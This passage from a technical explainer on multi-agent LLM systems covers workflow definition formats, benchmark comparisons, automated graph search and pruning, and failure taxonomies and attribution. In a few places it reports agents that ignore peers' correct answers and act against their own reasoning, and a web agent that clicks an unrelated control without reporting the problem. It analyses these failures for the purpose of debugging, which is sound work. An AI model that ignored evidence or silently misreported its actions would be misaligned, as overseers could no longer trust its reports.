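| Last `else` | No test | `SupportAgent` runs |

The support agent, which may have no access to payments, writes a polite reply about how returns work, and the run ends normally, without an error. A label such as "Billing question" would also send the request to the support agent, because it doesn't exactly match "Billing".

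The fault is hard to see in the file because the file contains the agents' names but not their role prompts. Those are stored with the agents in a project on Foundry, Microsoft's platform for hosting them. Someone who wanted better statistics could add "Refund" to the triage prompt without opening the file that has to route it.

### Finding and repairing the fault

The quickest way to find such a fault is to count labels and routes separately. Suppose that in one week the triage agent labels 300 requests "Billing", 250 "Sales", 390 "Support" and 60 "Refund", but the support agent runs 450 times, 60 more than the number of "Support" labels. The developer opens the saved state of one of those 60 extra runs and finds that the category, "Refund", is correct but no condition matches it. The developer therefore needs to fix the routes rather than the triage agent.

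Somebody who knows the business first has to decide who handles refunds. If it is billing, the repaired routes could look like this, using an action from Microsoft's reference that tries conditions in order and takes the first match:

```yaml
- kind: ConditionGroup
  id: route
  conditions:
    - condition: =Or(Local.Triage.Category = "Billing", Local.Triage.Category = "Refund")
      actions:
        - kind: InvokeAzureAgent
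          agent: {name: BillingAgent}
    - condition: =Local.Triage.Category = "Sales"
      actions:
        - kind: InvokeAzureAgent
          agent: {name: SalesAgent}
    - condition: =Local.Triage.Category = "Support"
      actions:
        - kind: InvokeAzureAgent
          agent: {name: SupportAgent}
  elseActions:
    - kind: RequestExternalInput
      prompt: {text: "Unknown label. Please take over this request."}
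      variable: Local.HandledBy
```

"Support" now has its own condition, and the last branch passes any unknown label to a person, who will notice the next unplanned label the day it first appears. The developer should also restrict the triage agent's output to the four labels and test the workflow with five requests, one for each label and one with an invented label, and check which agent ran each time.

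Restricting the output to the original three labels would have been a worse fix. The triage agent would have to file refund requests under one of the three, perhaps "Support". The number of labels would match the number of routes, but customers who wanted refunds would still reach the wrong agent.

### One definition for several runtimes

Microsoft's file runs only in Agent Framework, so a team that switches to LangGraph has to rewrite it. *Open Agent Specification (Agent Spec)* (Amini, Benajiba and colleagues, 2025) presents a common format from Oracle meant to avoid this.

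Everything in an Agent Spec file is a *component*, such as a model, a tool, an agent or a flow (Agent Spec's word for a graph). Each component has a type and an identifier. Other components can refer to it by its identifier, so a team can define a billing agent once and use it in several flows. Components that take inputs or produce outputs must declare the type of each value.

A flow has separate lists of control edges and data edges. A control edge leaves from a named branch of a node, and each branch may have only one, so it is always clear which node runs next. Control edges therefore can't start several nodes in parallel. Two data edges may lead to the same input, which then takes the value from whichever node ran last. In the refund system, the checker could use such an input to receive the coder's first answer and later its revised one.

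The file describes tools but contains no executable code. This makes files from unknown sources safer to load, but whoever runs one may have to supply the tools' code. An *adapter* for each framework translates the components into that framework's objects. Oracle's own runtime, WayFlow, needs no translation.

### Did one definition behave alike?

Amini and colleagues ran the same definitions on four runtimes, using three benchmarks. SimpleQA Verified has 1,000 factual questions, which the agents could research on the web. In BIRD-SQL, agents write database queries, and the researchers used 1,534 of its questions. In τ²-Bench, an agent serves simulated customers, in this case a retailer's. Scores are percentages.

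| Test | Model | WayFlow | LangGraph | AutoGen | CrewAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, one agent | GPT-4.1 mini | 79.0 | 75.5 | 67.9 | 81.1 |
| SimpleQA, one agent | Llama 3.3 70B | 79.2 | 77.6 | 54.9 | 82.3 |
| SimpleQA, flow | GPT-4.1 mini | 88.1 | 85.3 | – | – |
| BIRD-SQL, one agent | GPT-4.1 | 54.1 | 53.7 | 54.1 | 54.3 |
| BIRD-SQL, flow | GPT-4.1 | 55.5 | 55.9 | – | – |
| τ²-Bench, one agent | GPT-4.1 | 64.7 | 71.5 | 73.5 | 62.5 |
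| τ²-Bench, one agent | GPT-4.1 mini | 60.1 | 60.7 | 58.3 | 51.5 |

All the agent definitions ran wherever the runtime supported them, but the scores are similar across runtimes only on BIRD-SQL, even though the paper concludes that the agents behaved consistently. On SimpleQA, the gap between the best and worst runtime is 13 points with GPT-4.1 mini and 27 with Llama, which is far too large to be chance with 1,000 questions. The ranking also changes. CrewAI is best on SimpleQA and worst on τ²-Bench, while AutoGen goes from worst to best when the model is GPT-4.1.

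Even the agreement on BIRD-SQL is weak evidence, because a single call to GPT-4.1, without any agent, scored 54.4%, slightly more than the agent on any runtime. The agent's tools made no difference to accuracy there, so the choice of runtime was unlikely to affect it much. Speed did vary, from 5.7 seconds per question in LangGraph to 12.2 in CrewAI.

The researchers give plausible explanations for the gaps. Frameworks add different instructions to the same role prompt and request tool calls in different ways, and AutoGen could not handle the form of tool calling that Llama needed. A shared file therefore keeps the developer's text the same across frameworks, but not the complete prompt that reaches the model.

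These experiments also provide little evidence about moving graphs between runtimes, because most of them use one agent with tools. The two flows tested ran only on WayFlow and LangGraph, since AutoGen and CrewAI don't support flows of this kind. Scores on the two runtimes were within 3 points of each other for both flows, which is encouraging, but the sample is small.

### AgentSPEX

*AgentSPEX* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers another YAML format, with its own runtime. Its most useful distinction is between a `task`, which starts a new conversation, and a `step`, which continues the current one. A `task` receives only the values that the workflow's author inserts into the instruction, so the file shows exactly what goes into each call. Workflows can also include branches, loops with a limit, parallel operations and calls to other workflows.

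Its replay feature helps with debugging. A developer who has changed the fifth instruction can load the first four steps from an earlier run and call the model only for the rest. Any difference in the results then can't come from new answers to the first four steps, though the model's later answers may still vary between runs.

AgentSPEX scored highest on all seven benchmarks in the paper, often by small margins. On SWE-bench Verified it fixed 77.1% of the bugs, and the better of two other coding agents fixed 76.2%. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, it scored 100%, compared with 99.6% for GPT-5 with Python. The paper doesn't describe matching compute across the systems, and running a workflow step by step may use more.

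The most informative comparison is between a workflow whose steps the runtime enforces and the same workflow written in the model's prompt, where the model can deviate from it.

| Benchmark (model: GPT-5) | Questions | One prompt, no workflow | Workflow in the prompt | Workflow enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELAIPBench (AI research papers) | 403 | 37.2% | 33.8% | 43.7% |
| ChemBench (chemistry) | 90 | 78.9% | 77.8% | 83.3% |
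| SciBench (chemistry) | 213 | 85.9% | 87.8% | 90.6% |
| StemEZ (physical chemistry) | 216 | 82.9% | 84.7% | 86.6% |

Enforcing the workflow raised the ELAIPBench score by 10 points over the prompted version, or about 40 questions. The other gains were only four to six questions each. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model that has to interpret a workflow has less attention for the problem, and that shorter histories help when the input is a long paper. Both explanations fit the results, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

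AgentSPEX also argues that workflows stored in files survive a change of model better than prompts mixed into Python code. When Claude Opus 4.5 was replaced with 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, AgentSPEX's score fell by 0.2 points, one rival's by 1.2 and the other's by 6.8. The benchmark has 500 problems, too few to distinguish a loss of 0.2 points from one of 1.2. The rival that lost 1.2 points is therefore as much evidence against the claim as the other rival is for it.

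In a survey, 23 people with programming experience compared the same workflow written in AgentSPEX and LangGraph. They generally found AgentSPEX easier to read and get started with, but most preferred LangGraph for complex workflows. They read the two versions but didn't build anything, so the survey measures first impressions.

### How much the framework matters

In *Understanding Multi-Agent LLM Frameworks*, Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026) used their MAFBench tests to measure the framework's effect while keeping the model the same. They report that a framework's design alone can make a system more than 100 times slower, reduce its accuracy by up to 30% on tasks with a planning stage, and lower the success rate of coordinating agents from over 90% to under 30%. Each of these figures has a narrower meaning than this summary suggests.

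The latency figure comes from asking GPT-4o-mini "What is 2+2?" 50 times through each framework. The slowest, Concordia, took 117 times as long as a direct call, but it is built for social simulations and writes a narrative about each agent's actions in a shared world. LangGraph, AutoGen and the other general-purpose frameworks added far less. The fastest took 1.3 times as long as a direct call. A fixed delay like this matters for a service that answers short questions but hardly affects a research task that runs for ten minutes.

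The loss of accuracy comes from CrewAI requiring the model to first write a plan in a fixed format, which the framework then reads. With the open model GPT-OSS-20B, this lowered accuracy on 100 competition problems from 80% to 48%, and 49% of the responses broke the format. GPT-4.1 never broke the format, but its accuracy still fell from 86% to 60%, so format errors don't explain the whole loss.

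Orogat and colleagues recommend free-form plans instead, which they say preserve or improve accuracy in most settings. Their results support this only loosely. Across seven models and three tests, the fixed format lowered accuracy in 18 of 21 cases, and free-form plans lowered it in 14, usually by less. GPT-4.1 scored 94.2% on school mathematics without a plan, 80.7% with CrewAI's plan and 78.2% with a free-form plan. These results suggest that a capable model often does better without a separate planning call.

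In a test of memory, the choice of settings within OpenAI's agent toolkit or LangGraph could affect scores more than the choice between the two frameworks. OpenAI's toolkit scored 6.1% when it kept only the last 50 tokens of the conversation and 20.6% when it kept 8,192. LangGraph scored from 12.8% to 23.8%, depending on its memory settings.

To test coordination, the researchers simulated networks of up to 100 agents instead of running the frameworks. Each network determined which agents could message each other. When the agents had to agree on a single value, the fully connected network succeeded in three rounds at every size, while the sparser networks failed as they grew. With 100 agents, the fully connected network used 2.6 million tokens, compared with 10.7 million for a network made up mostly of local links, which needed 15 rounds. But when 100 agents had to pair off with neighbors,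 the fully connected network succeeded only 42% of the time, while two of the sparser networks reached 68%. A developer can build any of these networks in LangGraph, so the results are useful for deciding which edges to draw rather than which framework to install.

These tests give developers more reason to experiment with prompts, memory settings and routes than to change frameworks. The exception, from the Agent Spec results, is when a framework handles a model's tool calls badly, because no change to the graph will compensate for that.

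### What a validator can check

LangGraph checks a graph's structure when the developer compiles it, and would report a node that no route reaches. An Agent Spec loader can reject a flow without a start node, an agent without a model, or declared inputs that don't match a component's configuration. How much such checks can find becomes clearer from faults that someone might introduce into the support desk:

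| Fault | Can a program find it before the run? |
|---|---|
| A route leads to a node that doesn't exist | Yes |
| No route leads to the sales agent | Yes |
| A node expects a number and receives text | Yes, if both declare their types |
| A loop has no limit | Yes |
| A loop's exit condition never becomes true | Sometimes, but not when it depends on a model's answer |
| The triage agent uses a label that no condition mentions | Only if the definition lists the allowed labels |
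| Refunds go to an agent that can't see payments | Only if someone has written down which access refunds need |
| The triage agent labels a refund request "Sales" | No |

A program can check more of a system when the team writes more of it down. Wang and colleagues sketch how each step could have formal conditions that must hold before and after it, and they tried this on one module of a research agent. Requiring the category to be one of three labels would have stopped the "Refund" run immediately, but it would not have shown that the desk needed a fourth label or who should handle it.

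Moving a graph between runtimes is therefore a different problem from moving it between domains. An adapter between runtimes has to reproduce the graph's behavior because the task stays the same, but in a new domain that behavior may be wrong. For example, a dental clinic could load Microsoft's support desk unchanged, and it would pass every structural check. But if a patient wrote that their jaw had been swelling since yesterday, the message would not match "Billing" or "Sales", so the support agent would reply.

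## Searching for an agent graph automatically

The support desk's developer had to notice that refunds had no route and then add one by hand. Given a set of sample requests and their correct routes, a program could instead try many versions of the graph and keep the one that routes the most requests correctly.

### What the program searches

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AFlow*, write the problem as

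$$W^* = \arg\max_{W \in S} G(W, T)$$

$T$ is the task, in practice a set of sample questions. $S$ is the set of workflows (here, agent graphs) that the search can build, and $G$ is the score, usually the share of correct answers. A search can vary the edges and each call's model, prompt, temperature and output format.

The links alone give too many graphs to test. *Behavioral Probes for Information Flow in LLM Swarms* (2026) notes that $d$ possible links, each present or absent, give $2^d$ graphs. Six agents have 30 possible one-way links and so about a billion graphs. Testing all of them on 40 questions, with one call per agent, would take more than 250 billion calls. Prompts can be any text, so including them in the search makes the space practically unlimited. Search methods differ mainly in how they choose the few graphs they test.

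Two systems from 2024 set the pattern. GPTSwarm starts with every agent linked to every other and gives each link a probability. It samples $M$ graphs, scores them, and estimates how the average score would change with the link probabilities $\theta$:

$$\nabla_\theta\, E[u(G)] \approx \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} u(G_i)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(G_i)$$

Here $u(G_i)$ is the score of graph $i$, and $p_\theta(G_i)$ is the probability of drawing it. Suppose a link has probability 0.5, so the last factor is $+2$ for graphs with the link and $-2$ for graphs without it. Of ten sampled graphs, the five with the link average 80% correct and the five without it average 60%. The estimate is $(5 \times 0.8 \times 2 - 5 \times 0.6 \times 2)/10 = 0.2$. With a step size of 0.1, the link's probability rises to 0.52.

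ADAS, from *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024), searches over code instead of links, so its designs can include loops and conditions. A *meta agent*, a language model that designs other agents, reads an archive of earlier designs, describes a new idea and implements it in code. ADAS then scores the new design and adds it to the archive.

### One cycle of AFlow

AFlow also writes workflows as code, but arranges them in a tree. Each node is a complete workflow, and each branch is an edit that turned one workflow into another. To keep the search manageable, AFlow fixes the model, temperature and output format. It also supplies ready-made parts called *operators*, such as one that writes and runs Python and one that selects the best of several answers. In the main experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed the edits and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini ran the workflows.

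The published search on MATH began with a single model call, which solved 48.7% of the search problems. Round 2 added the Python operator (52.4%), and round 3 added a choice among several solutions (52.8%). Round 5 then went as follows:

1. *Select.* The program picked the workflow from round 3 as the parent.
2. *Edit.* Claude received the parent's code, the results of earlier edits to it, and logs of its answers beside the correct ones. It added a call that writes a detailed solution and changed the selection step to compare solutions from several approaches.
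3. *Run.* The program ran the new workflow five times on the search problems. The published scores fit a set of 119.
4. *Score.* The average was 55.1%, the highest of the search.
5. *Record.* The program stored the edit under round 3 as a success, for use in later edits to the same parent.

Selection is partly random. The candidates are the three best workflows so far and the initial one. With $n$ candidates and scores $s_i$, candidate $i$ has probability

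$$P(i) = \frac{\lambda}{n} + (1 - \lambda)\,\frac{e^{\alpha(s_i - s_{\max})}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha(s_j - s_{\max})}}$$

with $\lambda = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.4$. After 14 rounds on MATH, the three best scores were 55.1, 53.8 and 53.1. If the formula takes scores in percentage points, these workflows had probabilities of 43%, 27% and 22%, and the initial workflow had 8%. The program drew the third. Claude's edit lowered its score to 52.4%, and the program recorded a failure. The search ends after 20 rounds, or earlier if the best workflows stop improving.

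The scores of single edits are unreliable. Claude edited the round 2 workflow three times with the same stated purpose, and the results scored 52.8%, 52.4% and 47.2%. This 5.5-point spread is larger than round 5's 2.4-point gain over its parent. At least three other edits scored zero, probably because the code didn't run. The total gain is more credible, because the final workflow scored 56.2% on problems the search had not used.

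### What AFlow gained and what it cost

Zhang and colleagues used 20% of each benchmark for the search and the rest for the final test. The search set had 33 problems for HumanEval and 200 for HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine several facts. All the scores below come from GPT-4o-mini.

| Benchmark | One call | Vote over five | ADAS | AFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (F1) | 68.1 | 68.9 | 64.5 | 73.5 |
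| DROP, reading and arithmetic (F1) | 68.3 | 78.8 | 76.6 | 80.6 |
| HumanEval | 87.0 | 91.6 | 82.4 | 94.7 |
| MBPP | 71.8 | 73.6 | 53.4 | 83.4 |
| GSM8K | 92.7 | 92.7 | 90.8 | 93.5 |
| MATH, hardest problems | 48.6 | 50.4 | 35.4 | 56.2 |
| Average | 72.8 | 76.0 | 67.2 | 80.3 |

The paper's headline gain of 5.7% over hand-made methods is a relative figure, equal to 4.3 points over the vote, the best of those methods. ADAS did worse on average than a single call, although a rival team ran it.

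Much of AFlow's advantage probably comes from tools. Its biggest gain over the vote, 9.8 points, is on MBPP, where the winning workflow runs its program on the first test case of each problem and repairs it if it fails. The MATH workflow runs Python. The hand-made methods in the comparison only prompt the model in different ways, and a single agent with the same tools might have done as well. The winning workflows for MATH, MBPP and HotpotQA also generate several answers and select one, so part of what the search found was the known method of repeated sampling.

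On HotpotQA, a final model call shortens the answer to a name or phrase. This raises the F1 score even when the underlying answer is no better, because the shorter version matches the reference more closely. A team can add such a step to a single agent's prompt without running a graph search.

The finished workflows are cheap to run. On the 131 HumanEval test problems, AFlow's workflow cost $0.05 with GPT-4o-mini, while the five-answer vote cost $0.18. A single call per problem to the stronger GPT-4o cost $0.64 and scored 93.9%, slightly below AFlow's score.

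The search itself costs more. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) reports a cost of about $44 for one workflow on a different task, using the recommended 20 rounds. At the HumanEval prices, recovering $44 would take about 10,000 problems if the workflow replaced GPT-4o, or 45,000 if it replaced the vote. A small search set would reduce the cost, since most of it comes from running candidates. The search on MATH took up to $20 \times 5 \times 119 = 11{,}900$ workflow runs.

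A team may also have to repeat the search when it changes models. A workflow found for HumanEval using DeepSeek-V2.5 scored 94.7% on that model but 90.8% on GPT-4o-mini, which is below the simple vote's score.

### AgentDropout removes links and agents

AFlow starts with one call and adds to it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentDropout*, start with a full group that talks for several rounds, and remove what contributes least. The role prompts stay fixed. The method has five steps:

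1. Give every possible link, within a round or from one round to the next, a weight of 0.5.
2. Sample 10 or 20 graphs, using the weights as probabilities and excluding loops. Score the graphs on training questions and adjust the weights within rounds by GPTSwarm's method. Repeat.
3. In each round, remove the 10% or 20% of agents whose links have the lowest total weight.
4. Reset the remaining weights to 0.5 and train them again, this time with a penalty that favors simpler patterns of links.
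5. Remove the weakest 10% or 20% of links and draw the final graph from the rest.

With five agents and a rate of 20%, step 3 removes one agent per round, which reduces the possible links within a round from 20 to 12, and step 5 reduces them to about ten. An agent removed from one round can still take part in another. In one example, a historian is missing from the first round and a general expert from the second.

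Each search used only 40 training questions. The table shows average accuracy over six benchmarks: MMLU, HumanEval and four sets of mathematics problems, including GSM8K.

| Model | One agent, step by step | Full group | After AgentDropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 65.6% | 65.7% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 90.1% | 90.8% | 91.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 91.3% | 92.7% | 93.7% |

With Llama, the method reduced the group's average token use per benchmark from 5.7 million to 4.1 million. A single agent used 0.18 million, so the pruned group still used about as many tokens as 23 of its answers. Wang and colleagues did not compare the group with a vote over 23 such answers, so their results don't show that it does better than a single agent using the same number of tokens.

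The paper describes training as needing relatively little compute because it uses so few questions. But every update requires running 10 or 20 sampled groups, and the method trains the weights twice.

### Does it matter which links go?

A pruned group can do well simply because the full group had a lot of unnecessary conversation. When Wang and colleagues raised the removal rates for both agents and links to 80%, the Llama group scored 66.0%, about the same as the full group, with a fifth of the tokens. To test whether the learned choices mattered, they replaced one step at a time with random removal. Removing agents at random lowered the average from 68.7% to 66.7%, and removing links at random lowered it to 66.1%.

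An independent test found that AgentDropout had no accuracy advantage over random pruning. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Efficiency Methods for Multi-Agent Systems*, tested AgentDropout, GPTSwarm and three other pruning methods with the same agents, prompts and starting graphs. They used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks, and compared each result with a graph pruned at random by the same amount. On average, AgentDropout raised accuracy by 0.5 points and random pruning by 0.7, though AgentDropout saved somewhat more tokens. Of the five methods, only DAGP had a clear average advantage over random pruning (+1.3 points against +0.1).

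Across all five methods, learned pruning averaged −0.8 points and random pruning −0.4. Learned pruning ranks lower because of one case, in which GPTSwarm cut an essential link in a chain of agents and accuracy on GSM8K fell by 86 points. Without that case, learned pruning would average about +0.1. Repeated runs on MMLU varied by 0.6 to 2.1 points, so neither figure is much evidence of a difference between learned and random pruning. The test also removed each method's own prompts, which may matter more than the links. *Multi-Agent Design* (2025), which introduces a rival method, reports that GPTSwarm's graph search mostly saved computation, while optimizing prompts did more for accuracy.

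### A different graph for each question

AFlow and AgentDropout produce one graph for a whole set of questions, so an easy question costs about as much as a hard one. Su, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Difficulty-Aware Agentic Orchestration for Query-Specific Multi-Agent Workflows*, instead train a small network to estimate each question's difficulty $d$, between 0 and 1. The number of layers in the workflow is then

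$$L = \max(1, \lceil d \cdot L_{\max} \rceil)$$

When the maximum is five layers, a question of difficulty 0.15 gets one layer and a question of difficulty 0.7 gets four. Other networks choose the operators in each layer and the model for each operator. During training, a correct answer lowers the difficulty estimate and a wrong one raises it.

Su and colleagues report that their system does 3.5% to 15.2% better than earlier automated methods on six benchmarks. But it can send hard questions to a stronger model, while most of the earlier methods use only one model, so the gain may not come from the graphs. The evidence for using a separate graph for each question is therefore no stronger than AFlow's.

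*Multi-Agent System Search via Active Substructure-aware Policy Optimization* (2026) trains its search method with GPT-4o-mini, then runs the resulting systems on two current models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The method ranked first of five on all three benchmarks with each model. This ranking doesn't show whether any of the search methods beats a vote that uses the same number of tokens. *Learning to Compose for Cross-domain Agentic Workflow Generation* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents CapFlow, which avoids a new search by training a model to write each workflow in one pass.

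### When an accident looks like good design

A search keeps whatever raises the score on its sample, including features that work only because of how the questions were chosen. Suppose all 40 training questions are true-or-false, and the search compares two versions of the final agent that both reach the right conclusion on 34 questions.

| Final agent | 40 true-or-false questions | 30 true-or-false, 10 multiple-choice |
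|---|---|---|
| Answers in its own words | 75% | 75% |
| Always outputs "True" or "False" | 85% | 64% |

The first agent loses four points out of 40 because the scoring program can't find the answer in the agent's prose. The second agent never has that problem, so the search keeps it. But the second agent can't give a valid answer to a multiple-choice question. If a quarter of the sample had been multiple-choice, the search would have kept the first agent.

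In *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown*, Jang and Kim (2026) tuned a system on true-or-false questions and then asked it which of several actions could have prevented a crime. Its final agent, the "Answer Synthesizer", replied "True" instead of choosing one of the actions.

Neither more true-or-false questions nor a held-out test from the same collection would have prevented this, because all the questions would share the feature. Such a test protects only against luck, which can make the best of many designs look better than it is.

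The sample has to include every type of question and answer that the system will handle, even the rare ones, to expose workflow features that merely suit the sample. Someone should also read the winning workflow and check whether each step helps solve the problem or only improves the score. In AFlow's HotpotQA workflow, the call that shortens the answer would fail this check if users wanted an explanation.

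## Finding out why a run failed

A graph search scores each run by its final answer, as most evaluations do, but it is hard to tell from the answer how the agents reached it. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that had to work out how long a painter needs for the last 7 of 12 rooms, at 7 hours each. It answered 14 hours, read another agent's correct solution of 49 hours, agreed with it, and then answered 14 again. If a third agent had also answered 49, a vote would have returned the right answer, and anyone checking only that answer would have missed that one agent had ignored the others.

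An answer can also be right without evidence. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023. One run produced the accepted answer, 30%, along with a statement that it was based on general historical patterns instead of the weather records.

Wrong answers are just as ambiguous, because the cause may be the agents' reasoning or something else, such as the format of their output. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents in which later agents turned weak early evidence into a confident probability without checking it. *MASLab* (2025) found that 57% of AgentVerse's failures on MATH with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model were format errors that left the system without a final answer.

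### Fourteen failure modes

Cemri and colleagues built the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) from *traces*, the full logs of runs. Six experts read 150 traces from five frameworks and noted what went wrong, without starting from a list of categories. Three annotators then labelled five traces in each of three rounds, discussing their disagreements and revising the definitions after each one. In the final rounds, their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

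$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of labels on which two annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Human annotators still reached a kappa of 0.79 on two frameworks that were not used to write the definitions.

OpenAI's o1 model then labelled all 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. In a test, it agreed with human labels 94% of the time. Most failure modes are absent from most traces, so chance alone would produce about 74% agreement. Kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.77. The model missed 23% of the failures that people had found, and about one in six of the failures it reported was a false alarm.

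| Group | Failure mode | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Breaking a requirement of the task | 11.8% |
| | Acting outside the assigned role | 1.5% |
| | Repeating finished steps | 15.7% |
| | Losing recent conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Not recognizing when to stop | 12.4% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.4%) | Restarting the conversation without reason | 2.2% |
| | Not asking about unclear or missing information | 6.8% |
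| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Withholding information another agent needs | 0.85% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
| Verification (23.5%) | Ending too early | 6.2% |
| | Checking nothing, or only part of the work | 8.2% |
| | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% |

The percentages add up to 100, so they are shares of all the failures found, not of runs. The four most common modes make up 53%, and a single agent could show any of them. Withholding information and ignoring a peer, which require several agents, together make up less than 3%. The study has no labelled single-agent runs for comparison, so we can't tell from it how many of these failures come from using a team.

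Cemri and colleagues' data show that the model matters a great deal, though they argue that better models won't be enough and that systems need better design. Runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT had 6.9 failure modes on average with the small CodeLlama 7B and 2.5 with Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. Design also matters. With GPT-4o, MetaGPT had 60–68% fewer failures than ChatDev in the first two groups but 1.56 times as many in verification, perhaps because ChatDev has separate review and testing stages.

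A label also doesn't explain why a run failed. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a later taxonomy, allows several labels per run because causes often interact, and warns against treating automatic labels as definitive.

### Failure rates and attempted repairs

Overall failure rates in Cemri and colleagues' study ranged from 41% to 86.7%, but the frameworks ran on different benchmarks. In a separate experiment in their paper, AG2 failed on about 15% of school mathematics problems. Luan and colleagues compared frameworks more fairly by running them all with the same model (DeepSeek V4 Flash) on the same 200 difficult web tasks. AG2 failed on at least 85.5% of the tasks, Magentic-One on 90.5% and CrewAI on 92%.

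Cemri and colleagues tried to repair two systems, AG2 and ChatDev, first by improving the prompts and then by changing how the agents worked together. AG2's new arrangement had a solver, a coder and a verifier. In ChatDev's new arrangement, work went back for revision until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that the program satisfied every review.

| Version | AG2 with GPT-4, mathematics | AG2 with GPT-4o, mathematics | ChatDev, 32 programs | ChatDev, HumanEval |
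|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.75% | 84.25% | 25.0% | 89.6% |
| Improved prompts | 89.75% | 89.00% | 34.4% | 90.3% |
| New arrangement | 85.50% | 88.83% | 40.6% | 91.5% |

The largest gain, 15.6 points, was a rise from 8 programs to 13. Even if the 13 included all of the original 8, a difference this one-sided would arise by chance one time in 16. The extra revision rounds also used more calls, and the original system did not get the same budget. Both new versions of AG2 included a sentence telling agents what to answer when a problem lacked necessary data. Some problems in this benchmark are unsolvable for that reason, so part of the gain may come from that sentence.

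### Naming the agent and the step

MAST describes the kind of failure. *Failure attribution* means naming the agent responsible and the decisive step, which is the earliest step where a correct action would have made the run succeed. The Who&When benchmark introduced this task in 2025, with 184 human-labelled failed runs. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best models at the time named the right step in less than 10% of cases.

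Later attempts did better, though the faulty step has remained much harder to identify than the agent responsible. *DeFA* (2026) tested three models that read the Who&When traces step by step. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 new failures with complete logs and gave a tool-using agent the correct answer to each task. *CatchBench* (2026) tested eleven models, and GPT-5.5 did best.

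| Test | Agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| *DeFA*, Who&When traces | 41–47% | 22–27% |
| Chen and colleagues, no agent inputs or system details | 54% | 17% |
| The same failures, complete logs | 66% | 30% |
| The same, with replay | 67% | 33% |
| *CatchBench*, GPT-5.5 | – | 45% |

The tests use different failures, so the table doesn't measure progress over time. In additional runs for *CatchBench*, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 still failed to identify about half of the faulty steps. The most useful comparison is within Chen and colleagues' experiment, where complete logs nearly doubled accuracy in identifying the faulty step. A developer who saves what agents wrote but not what they read loses much of the evidence needed to find that step.

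Models may also be better at this than their scores suggest, because the labels are uncertain. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 Who&When cases and doubted the label in 14. Some of these runs contained several attempts, each with its own mistake. In one, Magentic-One's orchestrator told the web agent to click a control that didn't exist, and the web agent clicked an unrelated one without reporting the problem, so an annotator could blame either agent. GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the doubtful ones. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore keeps the views of several annotators instead of requiring them to agree on one step.

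*Who&When Pro* avoids the labelling problem by replaying the beginning of a successful run exactly and then injecting an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark keeps only the errors that make the run fail. This produced 12,326 failed runs with a known cause, but the injection can leave clues to where the error is. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one agent's runs, no reasoning followed the injected error. A method could therefore locate the error 99.7% of the time by choosing the last step with any reasoning, without understanding what had gone wrong.

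Injected errors can still be useful for training. *AgenTracer* trained an 8-billion-parameter model on replayed and injected failures. The model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 by up to 18.18% on Who&When, whose failures were not injected. Developers can best use any of these models to produce a shortlist of steps to check. In *DeFA*'s test, the models came within three steps of the labelled step about 60% of the time.

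### Why one successful rerun proves little

If a developer finds a suspicious step, changes a prompt and sees the next run succeed, the change may not be the reason, because results can vary between identical runs. Luan and colleagues repeated 54 successful runs three times each, with the same settings and the temperature at zero, and in 39 cases at least one repeat failed. Success can also occur by chance. If a system solves a task 20% of the time, at least one of three reruns will succeed with probability $1 - 0.8^3 = 0.49$, even if the developer's change did nothing.

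Replay removes some of this randomness because only the steps from the change onward run live, as in AgentSPEX. Luan and colleagues' software also records tool responses and checks that each replayed request matches the original. The live steps can still vary, and the outside world can change between runs. In one replay, Wikipedia rejected a request it had answered in the original run.

They then compared ways of repairing 536 failed runs:

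| Method | Attempts | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Run the whole task again | up to 3 | 6.9% |
| Run it again after self-reflection | up to 3 | 4.3% |
| Run it again with a critic's advice | up to 3 | 3.7% |
| Replay from a random step | 1 | 3.7% |
| Replay from the last step | 1 | 1.3% |
| Replay from a suspicious step, with advice about the symptom | 1 | 20.2% |

The last method both chose the step and gave specific advice, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. Ma and colleagues edited the orchestrator's plan or its instructions and replayed the run from that point, which repaired 18% of Magentic-One's failures on AssistantBench and 28% on GAIA. These edits can't give an agent an ability it lacks, such as searching within a web page.

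Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, add a control to replay. They replace one action and let the agent continue five times, then repeat the original action at the same point and again let the agent continue five times. The effect of the change is

$$\frac{\text{successes with the new action}}{5} - \frac{\text{successes with the original action}}{5}$$

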